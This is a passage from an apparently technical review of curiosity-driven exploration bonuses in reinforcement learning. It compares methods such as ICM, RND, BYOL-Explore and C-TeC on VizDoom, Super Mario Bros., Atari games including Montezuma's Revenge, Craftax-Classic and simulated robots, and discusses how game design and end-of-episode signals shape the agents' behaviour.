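*VizDoom* is a research version of *Doom*, a first-person shooting game set in a three-dimensional world. The map had nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. An episode lasted at most 2,100 steps, and even an agent that knew the way needed more than 250 to reach the farthest rooms. The curious agent learned to follow corridors from room to room and often reached the farthest ones, while an agent that moved at random tended to get stuck against a wall. The published evidence is five maps of visited rooms, three for curious agents and two for random ones.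 The maps show how far a curious agent can get in a good episode, but they don't measure its average performance.

Pathak and colleagues also measured how often agents found a vest when finding it earned a task reward of 1, running each method three times. From a room 270 steps away, A3C, a standard learning algorithm, never learned to find the vest, but with curiosity added it succeeded in all three runs. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three. They then replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from various distributions, and none of those agents reached the vest from 270 steps away. The agent therefore needed a bonus that carried some information about its situation. Pure noise carries none, so it is a weaker comparison than the random bonus of Mahankali and colleagues, which depended on the state.

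In *Super Mario Bros.*, the player runs and jumps through a level while avoiding enemies and gaps. The Mario agents received no reward except curiosity. The game is hard for a beginner that presses buttons at random, because a long jump can require choosing the same action 12 times in a row. The agent still learned to cross more than 30 percent of the first level, and it learned to dodge and kill enemies along the way. It got no further than a pit 38 percent of the way through, which takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear. The agent always died there, so it had no evidence that the level continued on the other side.

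The agent covered an average distance of 711 in the game's units, but few attempts ended near that distance. About half ended within 200 units, while about a third went beyond 600, and those must have averaged well over 1,000. Results also varied between levels. After the same amount of training, agents trained from scratch on the second level averaged 400, while those trained from scratch on the third averaged 12. More than three times as much training raised the third-level average only to 42.

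The agents may not have learned to stay alive from curiosity alone. Burda and colleagues criticized earlier experiments without a task reward for overlooking the end-of-episode signal. If training treats death as the end of reward, an agent has an incentive to avoid death, whatever the reward is for.

### Fifty-four environments

In a large-scale 2018 study, Burda, Pathak and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments.

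| Environment | Number | How they measured behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 48 | Game score |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | 1 | Game reward and levels reached |
| *Pong* with a curious agent on both sides | 1 | Length of games |
| Juggling with a simulated paddle | 1 | Number of bounces |
| Simulated walking "ant" | 1 | Videos |
| Mazes, one with a television and one without | 2 | Reaching a goal |

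The 52 environments other than the mazes test pure exploration, but agents in the published maze results also received a reward at the goal. In the maze without a television, agents with only that reward never found the goal, because nine rooms were too many to cross by chance. Agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

The agents saw the last four screens in grey, at 84 by 84 pixels, and learned with PPO. In most environments, 128 copies of the game ran in parallel. Curiosity was their only reward. Burda and colleagues also withheld the end-of-episode signal, so for the agent, dying was an ordinary step that led to the start of a new game. They kept nearly the same settings everywhere and usually averaged the results of three runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions.

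Withholding the signal kept the agents from learning about the score indirectly. But because the study did not change the games' design, its results do not show how much of the agents' behavior came from the bonus and how much came from that design.

### Scores on the Atari games

After a preliminary comparison on eight Atari games and Mario, Burda and colleagues kept two of their four feature sets for the full collection. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a random agent in 75 percent of the 48 games, and agents with random features did so in 70 percent. The appendix gives 71 and 67 percent for most of the training period. These figures differ from the first pair by only about two games, perhaps because the comparisons were made at different points in training. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55 percent of the games.

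These percentages are unlikely to be luck. If curiosity had no effect on scores, a curious agent would beat a random agent in about 24 of the 48 games, and the chance of it winning at least 32 would be less than 2 percent. But a random agent is easy to beat, because it presses buttons without regard to what is on the screen.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity*, give scores for three Atari games that show how low the standard for success can be. They trained agents on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) alone and on RND alone. They also trained an agent on ICM plus the task reward, for twice as many steps. The scores for random play and human players come from earlier work.

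| Game | Random play | RND alone | ICM alone | ICM plus task reward | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 228 | 206 | 374 | 1,525 | 7,128 |
| *Kangaroo* | 52 | 412 | 557 | 12,923 | 3,035 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 607 | 413 | 2,787 | 6,952 |

In *Alien* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, ICM closed only about 2 percent of the gap between random play and human play, and in *Kangaroo* 17 percent, though all three results would count as wins by the 2018 study's standard. Gao and colleagues' new bonus, which measures how much the outputs of two learning networks differ for a screen, did somewhat better on average but scored in the same range. The agent that also received the task reward did far better in every game, and in *Kangaroo* it scored more than 20 times as much as the agent with curiosity alone.

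The learning curves in the 2018 study by Burda and colleagues are better evidence than the percentages. An agent could beat random play through some fixed habit, such as holding down the fire button, without having learned anything useful from curiosity, but its score would then stay flat during training. Most of the curves went up, so the agents got better at the games while training on a reward that did not depend on the score. In some games they scored nearly as well as agents trained on the score itself. One example is *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and each missing brick makes the ball's next moves less familiar.

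In other games the curves stayed near the level of random play or went down. Burda and colleagues name *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as failures and suggest that either the score in such games has little to do with exploration or the agent explored badly. Better exploration would raise the score only in the second case. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right for which game.

Three runs are also too few to give much confidence in the result for any single game. In a side experiment, Burda and colleagues added the bonus to the task reward in five games where points are rare, and the average score rose in four of them. In one of these, *Venture*, it rose from 0 to 416, with a standard error of 416. Since there were three runs and no negative scores, one run must have scored about 1,250 and the other two nothing.

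A tougher test would have compared the curious agents with agents trained the same way on a meaningless reward, such as the random bonus of Mahankali and colleagues. Without this control, some of the improvement over random play may come from training on any changing reward rather than from curiosity in particular.

### Rallies without a winner

*Pong* is the clearest example of a curious agent becoming skilled without pursuing the game's goal. Two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth, a player scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins. As the curious agent trained against the game's built-in opponent, its games kept getting longer while its score leveled off. Burda and colleagues concluded that it was maximizing the number of bounces instead of its points.

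The agent had learned to return the ball, which is most of what a good player needs. It would suit a designer who wanted a practice partner but not one who wanted a winner. An easy winning shot earns a point but ends the rally, so the game score favors taking it while the curiosity reward favors keeping the ball in play. The percentages don't reflect this difference, because an agent that keeps the ball in play loses points more slowly than a random one and so counts as a success.

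To find out how much of the behavior was due to the built-in opponent's fixed strategy, Burda and colleagues trained a curious agent to play both sides. The two paddles shared the first layers of one network, and each action combined a move for each paddle. Because every point for one side was a point against the other, they tracked the length of the games instead of the score. Rallies again grew longer, until the games exceeded a limit of the software that simulates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, the software began to cycle through random background colors and stopped responding to the agent's actions, and the learned policy collapsed.

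The long rallies therefore do not depend on the built-in opponent. But since a single learner controlled both paddles, the experiment gives little evidence about what two separate curious players would do. One might find it worthwhile to end the rally, and the other could not prevent it.

### Eleven levels of Mario, a juggler and an ant

Burda and colleagues also returned to *Super Mario Bros.* with about a hundred times as much training as in 2017, a faster simulator and PPO in place of A3C. Their agent passed several levels. When they raised the number of parallel games from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

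With 2,048 games, each update of the policy drew on 16 times as much experience. The comparison counts updates, not frames played, so it does not show that the larger set-up learned more from the same amount of play, and Burda and colleagues do not claim that it did. They conclude that a purely curious agent improves as the underlying learning algorithm gets better. This fits Pathak and colleagues' explanation for the pit, that the agent could not learn the long sequence of key presses. The bonus was much the same in both studies, but the amount of training and the algorithm both changed a great deal, so one cannot say how much each contributed.

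The other two tests used simulated physics environments from the Roboschool collection. For juggling, Burda and colleagues modified a version of *Pong* to have one paddle and two balls. The agent could push the paddle with five levels of force along each of two axes, for 25 possible actions. It learned to intercept and strike the balls when they came near, and the number of bounces rose during training. Control was harder than in the Atari games, which have much simpler physics, and the agent again received only pixels as input.

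The ant is a simulated robot with eight joints on a racetrack. Its usual task reward measures progress along the track, but a curious agent has no reason to prefer that direction, so that progress is a poor measure of whether it can walk. Burda and colleagues describe its behavior as "walking-like" and rely on videos as evidence. The result does not show how well or how far the ant could walk, and it is harder to assess than the juggling, for which there is a count.

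### C-TeC: a reward for unpredictable futures

The agents in the 2017 and 2018 studies earned reward for what they failed to predict one step ahead. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for being in situations that reveal little about where it will be later. They call the method C-TeC, for curiosity-driven exploration via temporal contrastive learning. It works as follows:

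1. The program stores the agent's past trajectories. From one of them it takes a state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ that followed, and a state $s_f$ that the agent reached $\Delta$ steps later. It draws $\Delta$ at random, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^\Delta$, so near futures are more likely than distant ones.
2. One network, $\phi$, turns the state and action into a list of numbers. A second network, $\psi$, does the same for the later state.
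3. Both networks train on a matching task. Given a state and action, they have to pick out the later state that really followed from among the later states of other examples. Training moves the lists of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs further apart.
4. The reward is the distance that remains between the two lists of a true pair:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \bigl\lVert \phi(s_t,a_t) - \psi(s_f) \bigr\rVert$$

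If the networks solved the matching task perfectly, the average reward would be

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s_f)}{p(s_f \mid s_t, a_t)}\right]$$

where $p(s_f)$ is how often the later state occurs in the whole store, and $p(s_f \mid s_t,a_t)$ is how often it follows this particular state and action. Suppose that a cave makes up 1 percent of all later states. At the mouth of the cave, the agent ends up inside half the time, and the cave contributes a term of $\log(0.01/0.5) = -3.9$. From an open field, it ends up there 2 percent of the time, and the term is $\log(0.01/0.02) = -0.7$. Being at the mouth of the cave gives away much more about the future, so it earns less.

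The same expression splits into two parts, one that is high when many different futures may follow and one that is high when those futures are places the agent already knows. Because the second part rewards familiar places, C-TeC is not a novelty reward, and the agent reaches new places only indirectly. It seeks out states with many possible continuations, some of which lead to new places that then enter the store. Mohamed and colleagues add that RND and ICM rewards eventually shrink to zero as the agent covers its environment, but the C-TeC reward does not.

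A reward of this kind can also keep an agent from finishing anything. In a small branching world that Mohamed and colleagues built as an illustration, moves beyond the first fork usually failed. The C-TeC agent learned to stay at the fork, from which it could still reach several places. Another bonus, ETD, rewards an agent for being many steps away from every earlier state in the episode. The ETD agent went to the end of a branch and tried to stay there. If the designer's goal had been at the end of that branch, only the ETD agent would have been useful.

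### Survival skills in Craftax-Classic

The main game in the C-TeC study descends from Crafter, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Crafter resembles a flat version of *Minecraft*. The player has to find food and water, sleep, fight monsters and make tools in a world that differs in every episode. The game records 22 achievements. Some are easy, such as collecting wood. Collecting a diamond is much harder because it takes an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. To build the furnace, the player must first make a wooden pickaxe and dig stone.

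This list makes Crafter more informative than a single game score because it shows which skills an agent has acquired. Hafner tested agents without a task reward for a million steps and combined each agent's success rates on the achievements into a score that gives extra weight to rare ones. RND scored 2.0 percent, and Plan2Explore, which plans how to reach states that should improve its world model the most, scored 2.1 percent. Random actions scored 1.6 percent and human experts scored 50.5 percent. The curious agents still occasionally collected coal and placed furnaces, which come several steps into the sequence of tools.

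The score covers all of training, so an agent gets credit for skills it later loses. Over the last 100,000 steps, the RND agent averaged 0.7 points of task reward per episode, while random actions earned 2.1. Each estimate is uncertain by more than a point, but the results suggest that an agent can explore more widely than a random one and still end up with a policy that earns no more reward.

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the game to run about 250 times faster and called the new version Craftax-Classic. A billion steps took less than an hour on one graphics processor. With that much experience, PPO trained on the task reward reached 90 percent of the maximum reward.

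Mohamed and colleagues gave their agents the same number of steps but no task reward. They compared C-TeC with RND, ICM, random actions and E3B, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. C-TeC had the highest total when they added up the success rates for all the achievements. This is a stricter test than the 2018 study's because it included other bonuses as well as random actions. The comparison did not include an agent trained on the achievements, so the best available reference for what is possible in the game is the 90 percent that Matthews and colleagues reached.

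The C-TeC agent received 1,345 numbers as input instead of pixels. They describe the nearby blocks and creatures and the player's health, hunger and possessions. This helped because making a tool directly changes an input, and many achievements consist of making or collecting something. Agents trained with the other bonuses had the same advantage, so it does not explain C-TeC's lead over them, but it does make the task different from the one the 2018 agents faced.

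The lead is also unlikely to come from looking far ahead. In Craftax-Classic, Mohamed and colleagues set the $\gamma$ that governs the choice of later states to 0.3, which puts 91 percent of the weight on the current state and the next one. The policy was still trained to value rewards many steps away, but the bonus itself hardly reached further ahead than an ordinary curiosity reward does. They also chose the distance measure that worked best in this game, which differed from the one that worked best for their robots. Such choices let the designer's measure of performance influence training through the settings, even though the agent never receives it as a reward.

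### The humanoid that left the maze

The robot tests in the C-TeC study had a simpler measure, the number of different positions that the agent reached. There were three simulated bodies: a four-legged ant in a large maze, a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, and an arm with a cube to move from one bin to another. For the arm, Mohamed and colleagues counted the positions of the cube. Each method trained for 500 million steps with five random seeds. C-TeC covered more positions than RND, ICM and APT, which rewards observations far from their nearest neighbors. They also tested an older bonus based on the errors of a forward model, with these results:

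| Environment | C-TeC | Forward-model bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 2,500 | 849 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 230 | 31 |
| Arm with a cube | 135,000 | 35,000 |

The comparison with ETD was closer. The two methods did about equally well with the ant, C-TeC was better with the humanoid though its results varied more, and ETD was better with the arm. C-TeC did clearly better in Crafter. But C-TeC had an advantage, because Mohamed and colleagues tried several settings for it and kept the best, while they ran ETD with the settings its inventors published.

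Counting positions is a fair test of exploration, but it is close to what these bonuses reward. The arm's task is to put the cube in a particular spot, and an agent that moves it to 135,000 different positions has not necessarily learned to leave it in that spot.

The humanoid produced the most surprising behavior. It has 17 joint controls, and even staying upright is difficult. The C-TeC agent learned to jump over the maze wall and escape, which no agent trained on the other bonuses did. Mohamed and colleagues present the jump as a sign of how complex a behavior can emerge without a task reward. Their measure favors jumping because it counts height as well as location on the floor. A designer who wanted an agile robot would also see the jump as a success, but one who wanted the robot to learn to walk around walls would need higher walls to prevent it.

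## Hard exploration games played without their score

In many Atari games, almost any active play earns some points, so a curious agent can beat random play without getting very far. Games that are hard to explore and seldom award points are a stricter test, and in 2016 Bellemare and colleagues listed seven: *Freeway*, *Gravitar*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!*, *Private Eye*, *Solaris* and *Venture*. Researchers have studied pure exploration most closely in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

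### Why *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a dungeon full of keys, doors and traps. The game has three levels, each with 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first points the explorer must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, take another ladder down, walk left, jump clear of an enemy and climb one more ladder to reach a key. Burda and colleagues write in the RND paper that later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, with deadly obstacles in between. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm that did well on many Atari games, scored zero on this one.

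A random agent finds the first key by luck once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Burda and colleagues trained most of their agents for about 490 million steps, enough for a random agent to leave the first room roughly a hundred times. But a random agent would not learn from those successes, and reaching the deeper rooms requires one success after another.

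### RND agents without the score

Burda and colleagues trained agents using only the RND bonus, which is the agent's error in predicting a random network's output. The agents had no access to the score or the number of rooms they had found. The game used *sticky actions*, repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a sequence of button presses. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

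The number of rooms the agents found depended on two settings. The first was whether the return stopped at "game over", which discourages risky moves, or continued into the next game. Agents explored more when it continued. The second was the discount factor. A reward 300 steps away counts for 5 percent of its value with a factor of 0.99 and 74 percent with 0.999. Agents found more rooms with the higher factor, reaching 21 in one of five runs. The best return was 6,700 points in four of those five runs.

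The average human score is 4,753, but comparing it with the agents' 6,700 overstates their performance, because 6,700 was their best score rather than their usual one. The agents received no end-of-episode signal in this setting, so information leaked through that signal cannot explain their success. In this game, adding the signal made exploration worse.

The score rose because the designers of *Montezuma's Revenge* put points on the way to new places. To get through a door, for example, an agent must first pick up a key, which earns points. But the score did not stay high. The agents scored best while interacting with objects, and once these interactions became repetitive, the bonus for them faded and the agents had no incentive to continue.

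This complicates the results standard, because the same reward produced a good player at one point in training and a worse one later. A designer could save a copy of the policy at its best, but would need the score to identify that point.

### BYOL-Explore

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, returned to predicting the future. Their bonus is a curiosity reward with features that the agent learns as it plays. One network, the encoder, turns each screen into features, and another keeps a summary of everything seen so far. From this summary and the actions that follow, the model predicts the features of each of the next eight screens. The features it has to match come from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. The reward for reaching the screen at step $t+1$ adds up the errors of all the earlier predictions of that screen:

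$$\ell_t = \sum_{p+q=t+1} \left\lVert \frac{g_{p,q}}{\lVert g_{p,q}\rVert_2} - \frac{f_{t+1}}{\lVert f_{t+1}\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $g_{p,q}$ is the prediction made at step $p$ for $q$ steps later, and $f_{t+1}$ is the target. Both are scaled to length 1, so each term is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a prediction at right angles to the target. The program then divides the reward by a running standard deviation and sets below-average rewards to zero, so that the agent concentrates on what it predicts worst.

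Agents trained with this reward alone found more than 20 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* on average over three runs. Guo and colleagues cite 17 rooms as the best published result for RND. Their own RND agents found fewer, but matched that result when given a memory of past screens.

The two studies differ in ways that have opposite effects on difficulty. In the BYOL-Explore runs the return stopped at "game over", which had made exploration harder for RND. But these runs did not use sticky actions, which add randomness, a particular problem for rewards based on predicting the future. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, changed BYOL-Explore so that it no longer rewards unpredictable events. The new version explored the game better than the original with sticky actions and about as well without them.

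Guo and colleagues also measured agents' scores in ten hard games played without the task reward. The table gives the highest score each agent reached during training, averaged over ten episodes and three runs.

| Game | BYOL-Explore | RND | ICM | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 10,965 | 1,442 | 692 | 7,128 |
| *Freeway* | 13 | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| *Gravitar* | 796 | 955 | 1,040 | 3,351 |
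| *H.E.R.O.* | 22,079 | 16,964 | 2,567 | 30,826 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 5,147 | 2,306 | 3 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | 1,499 | −84 | −8 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 5,496 | 4,309 | 469 | 69,571 |
| *Q\*bert* | 200,081 | 12,233 | 1,062 | 13,455 |
| *Solaris* | 4,298 | 2,897 | 2,852 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 101 | 400 | 158 | 1,188 |

BYOL-Explore beat RND in eight of the ten games and the average human in three. In *Q\*bert* it scored almost 15 times as much as a human, even though its reward never included the game's points. This is much stronger evidence of competence than beating random play.

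Playing from curiosity alone, BYOL-Explore scored far below human players in *Gravitar* and *Venture*, and below both of the other bonuses. When Guo and colleagues added the task reward, it reached 17,015 in *Gravitar* and 1,980 in *Venture*, both well above human scores. The agent could therefore play these games well, but curiosity alone did not lead it to do so. *Freeway* shows the same pattern, with 13 points on curiosity alone and 32 with the score added. Players score in *Freeway* by crossing the same road again and again, which probably soon stops being surprising.

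Two features of the test may have raised the scores. The scores are the highest reached during training, so they leave out any later decline like the one Burda and colleagues saw. The return also stopped at "game over", which gave the agents an extra incentive to stay alive, so the table isolates the effect of the bonus less cleanly than the RND runs did.

### Count bonuses without a score

Pseudo-counts brought the first big advance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent on both the score and a pseudo-count bonus. After 50 million frames it had seen 15 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had seen two. Ostrovski and colleagues also combined the score with a bonus, based on PixelCNN, in their main experiments, but when they trained an agent on the bonus alone, it still scored highly.

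*RIDE* (2020) includes another test of a count bonus with no task reward, in simple grid mazes rather than Atari games. The maze had ten rooms in a row, and each agent trained for 50 million frames. The table gives the farthest room reached.

| Bonus | Same maze every episode | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Counts | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

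Counting did as well as RND when the maze stayed the same, and both did badly when it changed. This is probably because almost everything in a new maze is new, so a bonus for lifetime novelty no longer singles out the next room. Like the fixed maze, *Montezuma's Revenge* has the same rooms in every game, so the room counts for RND and BYOL-Explore may overstate how well these bonuses would work in a changing world.

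### Adding the score

Agents that Burda and colleagues trained on the RND bonus plus the score averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* at the end of training. Agents trained with PPO on the score alone averaged 2,497. A third group received the score plus a forward model's prediction error and averaged 400, because they ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

RND did better with more computation. OpenAI, where Burda and colleagues developed it, reports nine runs that each used 1,024 parallel copies of the game. These runs averaged about 10,000 points, and each found 20 to 22 rooms. One of ten smaller but longer runs found all 24 rooms and once finished the level, for a return of 17,500.

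Without the score, the best RND agent had already found 21 rooms. The score therefore seems to add little to what an agent discovers and much more to what it keeps doing afterwards. OpenAI similarly says that curiosity leads the agent to new rooms and the score later brings it back to them. Letting the bonus return run past "game over" also mattered less when the agent received the score. Burda and colleagues think this was probably because the score preserved useful behavior.

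According to OpenAI, seemingly small details of the program made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could finish the level. Any single figure for RND's performance in this game therefore reflects a good deal of careful engineering.

### Playing with skulls and wasting keys

Even when agents received the score, the novelty bonus could lead them to do things that didn't help with the task. Once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started to play with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in *Pitfall!*. They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the bonus high.

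They also plotted the bonus over a single episode in which the agent passed through 17 rooms. It jumped when the agent picked up an object, got past an obstacle, narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life. This is a failure by the fidelity standard, since a designer who wants a good player wouldn't value losing a life as much as finding treasure. The harm is smaller by the results standard, because the agent plays with skulls after it has collected its points, and avoiding them takes the same skill it needed to get that far. A designer who also cared about keeping the agent safe would judge the behavior more harshly.

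The second problem is saving keys. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each works only once. To finish the level, the agent must enter a room behind two of these doors, so it has to save two keys and leave two of the other four doors shut. Those four doors are easier to find, and opening one earns points immediately. An RND agent usually spends its keys on them and only rarely finds the sequence that finishes the level.

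Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle *local exploration*, such as whether to touch or avoid a nearby object, but not *global exploration*, which requires coordinated decisions over a long time. The bonus for the final room cannot guide the agent there, because the agent receives it only on arrival. In the corridor, every step towards the coin entered a new cell, but here the agent has to pass up something new now to reach something new much later. The game's own points add to the problem, because they also encourage the agent to open the easy doors.

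### Do the bonuses help in other games?

Researchers usually developed bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* as well as testing them there. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) checked whether the gains carry over to other games. They added four bonuses, one at a time, to a strong learning algorithm called Rainbow: two kinds of pseudo-counts, RND and ICM. They compared these with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best but occasionally takes a random one. All agents received the score and played each of 60 games for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

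In *Montezuma's Revenge*, every bonus beat ε-greedy, which scored 780. ICM scored 2,796 and the other three bonuses scored between 4,652 and 5,199, with RND barely ahead of the older pseudo-counts. The advantage disappeared in the other hard games, and in *Gravitar* ε-greedy clearly beat every bonus. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. RND's final score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25 games, lower in 34 and equal in one.

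Ali Taïga and colleagues tried two remedies. They had first tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so they retuned RND and one of the pseudo-counts on five easier games, which helped in those five but not in easy games generally. They also extended training to a billion frames on a selection of games. In the hard games, scores mostly leveled off or fell, although RND kept improving in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

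Their results look very different from those of Burda and colleagues, who used PPO. The table shows both sets of results for the six hard games that both groups studied. PPO trained for about ten times as many frames, so the useful comparison is between each algorithm with RND and the same algorithm without it.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Rainbow | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |
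| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |

In *Venture* and *Private Eye*, RND looks essential if the learner is PPO but useless if it is Rainbow. *Montezuma's Revenge* was the only game where it substantially helped both. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may not need a bonus to make it revisit a rare but important event, because it stores its past experience and can train on that event many times. This fits what Sorg and colleagues found with the simulated bird, where a bonus helped by compensating for a weakness in the agent and stopped helping once the weakness was gone.

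The study measured how much a bonus helps when the agent is also rewarded for the score, so it does not contradict the pure exploration results, in which the bonus was the only reward. It does weaken the case for generalizing from those results, because they come largely from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which bonuses help most.

### Where the games stand

When the reward included the score, these games stopped being an open challenge well before 2025. BYOL-Explore beat the average human in eight of Guo and colleagues' ten games, and a version trained on longer sequences did so in all ten. Results still varied by method. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) modified RND so that the target network also learns, which keeps the bonus from fading too soon. Their best version reached an average top score of 14,973 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared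 with 6,689 for their own RND agents. In *Pitfall!* every method they tried scored zero, whereas BYOL-Explore had reached 25,176 a year earlier. They attribute the zeros to rooms that look alike and are full of moving objects, which kept the bonus high without leading the agent to treasure.

By 2026 researchers used the games mainly to compare bonuses. Jeong and colleagues, for example, tested their new target for RND on Atari games, while Mohamed and colleagues evaluated C-TeC in Craftax-Classic and on simulated robots. Playing without the score remains the harder test, and BYOL-Explore's 2022 results without it were below the human average in seven of ten games.

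## Why curiosity often matches the game score

A curiosity reward doesn't use the game score, yet agents trained on it alone beat random play in most Atari games. This could be because of how people design games, or because the agent still gets some information about the task. Researchers have also rewarded agents for avoiding surprise, and some of those agents became competent too.

### Progress as a source of novelty

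In *Breakout*, the player hits bricks with a ball, and each brick hit disappears and earns points. Every game starts with a complete wall, so a curious agent soon learns to predict that screen well. Each hit leaves a gap, and the gaps form patterns that the agent has rarely seen. Its prediction error therefore tends to rise as it breaks more bricks, which also raises the score. When the agent runs out of lives, the complete wall returns and the error drops.

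Burda and colleagues give this account in their large-scale study. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that the reward spiked early in training when the agent saw a new arrangement of bricks, and again after several hours when the agent first cleared the level.

Burda and colleagues suggest that this holds more widely because game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at leading people through a sequence of experiences. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a player has to get past enemies and gaps to see the new scenery further along the level.

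The match in *Bowling* is more accidental. The curious agent played better than agents trained on the game's points, which the experimenters had clipped to a limited range. OpenAI thinks the scoreboard attracted the agent because it flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. If so, the agent learned to bowl strikes to see the flashing, and the same reward would presumably have produced a bad bowler if the board had flashed after bad throws instead.

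The design explanation fits these cases, but Burda and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. They did not test it, for example by removing the flashing or moving the new scenery to places that take no skill to reach. It also has exceptions, such as the curious *Pong* player that prolonged rallies instead of winning points.

### What the end of a game gives away

Game software normally signals when a game has ended, and the learning program then counts no reward beyond that point. This turns any positive reward into a reward for survival. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its return is 39.5 if it dies after 50 steps, 86.6 if it dies after 200, and 100 if it never dies.

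According to Burda and colleagues, a reward of +1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score in some games, including *Breakout*, even though it contains nothing about bricks or paddles. An agent can survive in *Breakout* only by returning the ball, and a ball in play breaks bricks. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent would try to die as soon as possible. A curiosity reward is never negative, so it also favors survival if the agent receives the end-of-episode signal.

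Burda and colleagues therefore withheld the signal. When a game ended, the program still added the return it expected from the start of the next game. A constant reward of 1 then gives a return of 100 whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

The curious agents still avoided dying, because death took them back to an opening they could already predict. Suppose an agent has reached a place where it earns a curiosity reward of 1 per step, while the opening earns only 0.2, and it needs 100 steps to get back. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a return that continues past death, staying alive is worth 100 and dying is worth about 49. If the return stopped at death, dying would be worth 0.

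In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues argue that the smaller penalty is closer to how people play. They imagine a player, Alice, who attempts a risky maneuver to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, her only penalty is the boredom of replaying the opening. An agent that treated failure as the loss of all future reward might never attempt it. This is consistent with their *Montezuma's Revenge* result, in which agents explored more when the return continued past "game over".

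When Burda and colleagues combined the novelty reward with points, they let the novelty return continue past "game over" but stopped the return from points there. If the return from points also continued, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

The remaining penalty for dying comes from the games, which send the player back to the same starting point. If a game restarted somewhere new each time, a curiosity reward might encourage the agent to die.

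### Other ways the task gets in

An agent trained without the score or the end-of-episode signal still learns in a setting that people have arranged. Pathak and colleagues gave their *Doom* agent only movement actions, so it could not spend time shooting. They reduced the *Mario* controls to 14 actions and, during training, repeated each chosen action six times, which makes the game's long jumps easier.

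The choice of observations also affects how closely curiosity matches the score. OpenAI points out that a hard-to-predict change in the score can be rewarding if the score appears on the screen, so an agent can respond to the score without ever receiving it as a reward. Burda and colleagues also took their image format and network design largely from earlier Atari research, most of which aimed at high scores.

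The score can also affect the results when researchers use it to choose settings, as with C-TeC, or to choose when to stop, as when a study reports the best score reached during training. Burda and colleagues limited the first problem by using nearly the same settings in every game.

### Counting boxes in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested how much the choice of observations can matter. In their main experiment, set in a simulated play area with walls, ramps and movable boxes, hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for keeping them in view. Neither side was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps, but competition made them useful. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to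 lock the ramps away first.

For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents in the same area on a count-based bonus alone, and changed what the bonus counted:

| What counted as a state | Number of agents | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the boxes on the floor | 1 | Most movement by the agent and the boxes |
| Positions, rotation and velocity of the boxes | 1 | Less movement |
| Everything the agents could observe | 1 to 3 | Less movement, especially of the boxes |

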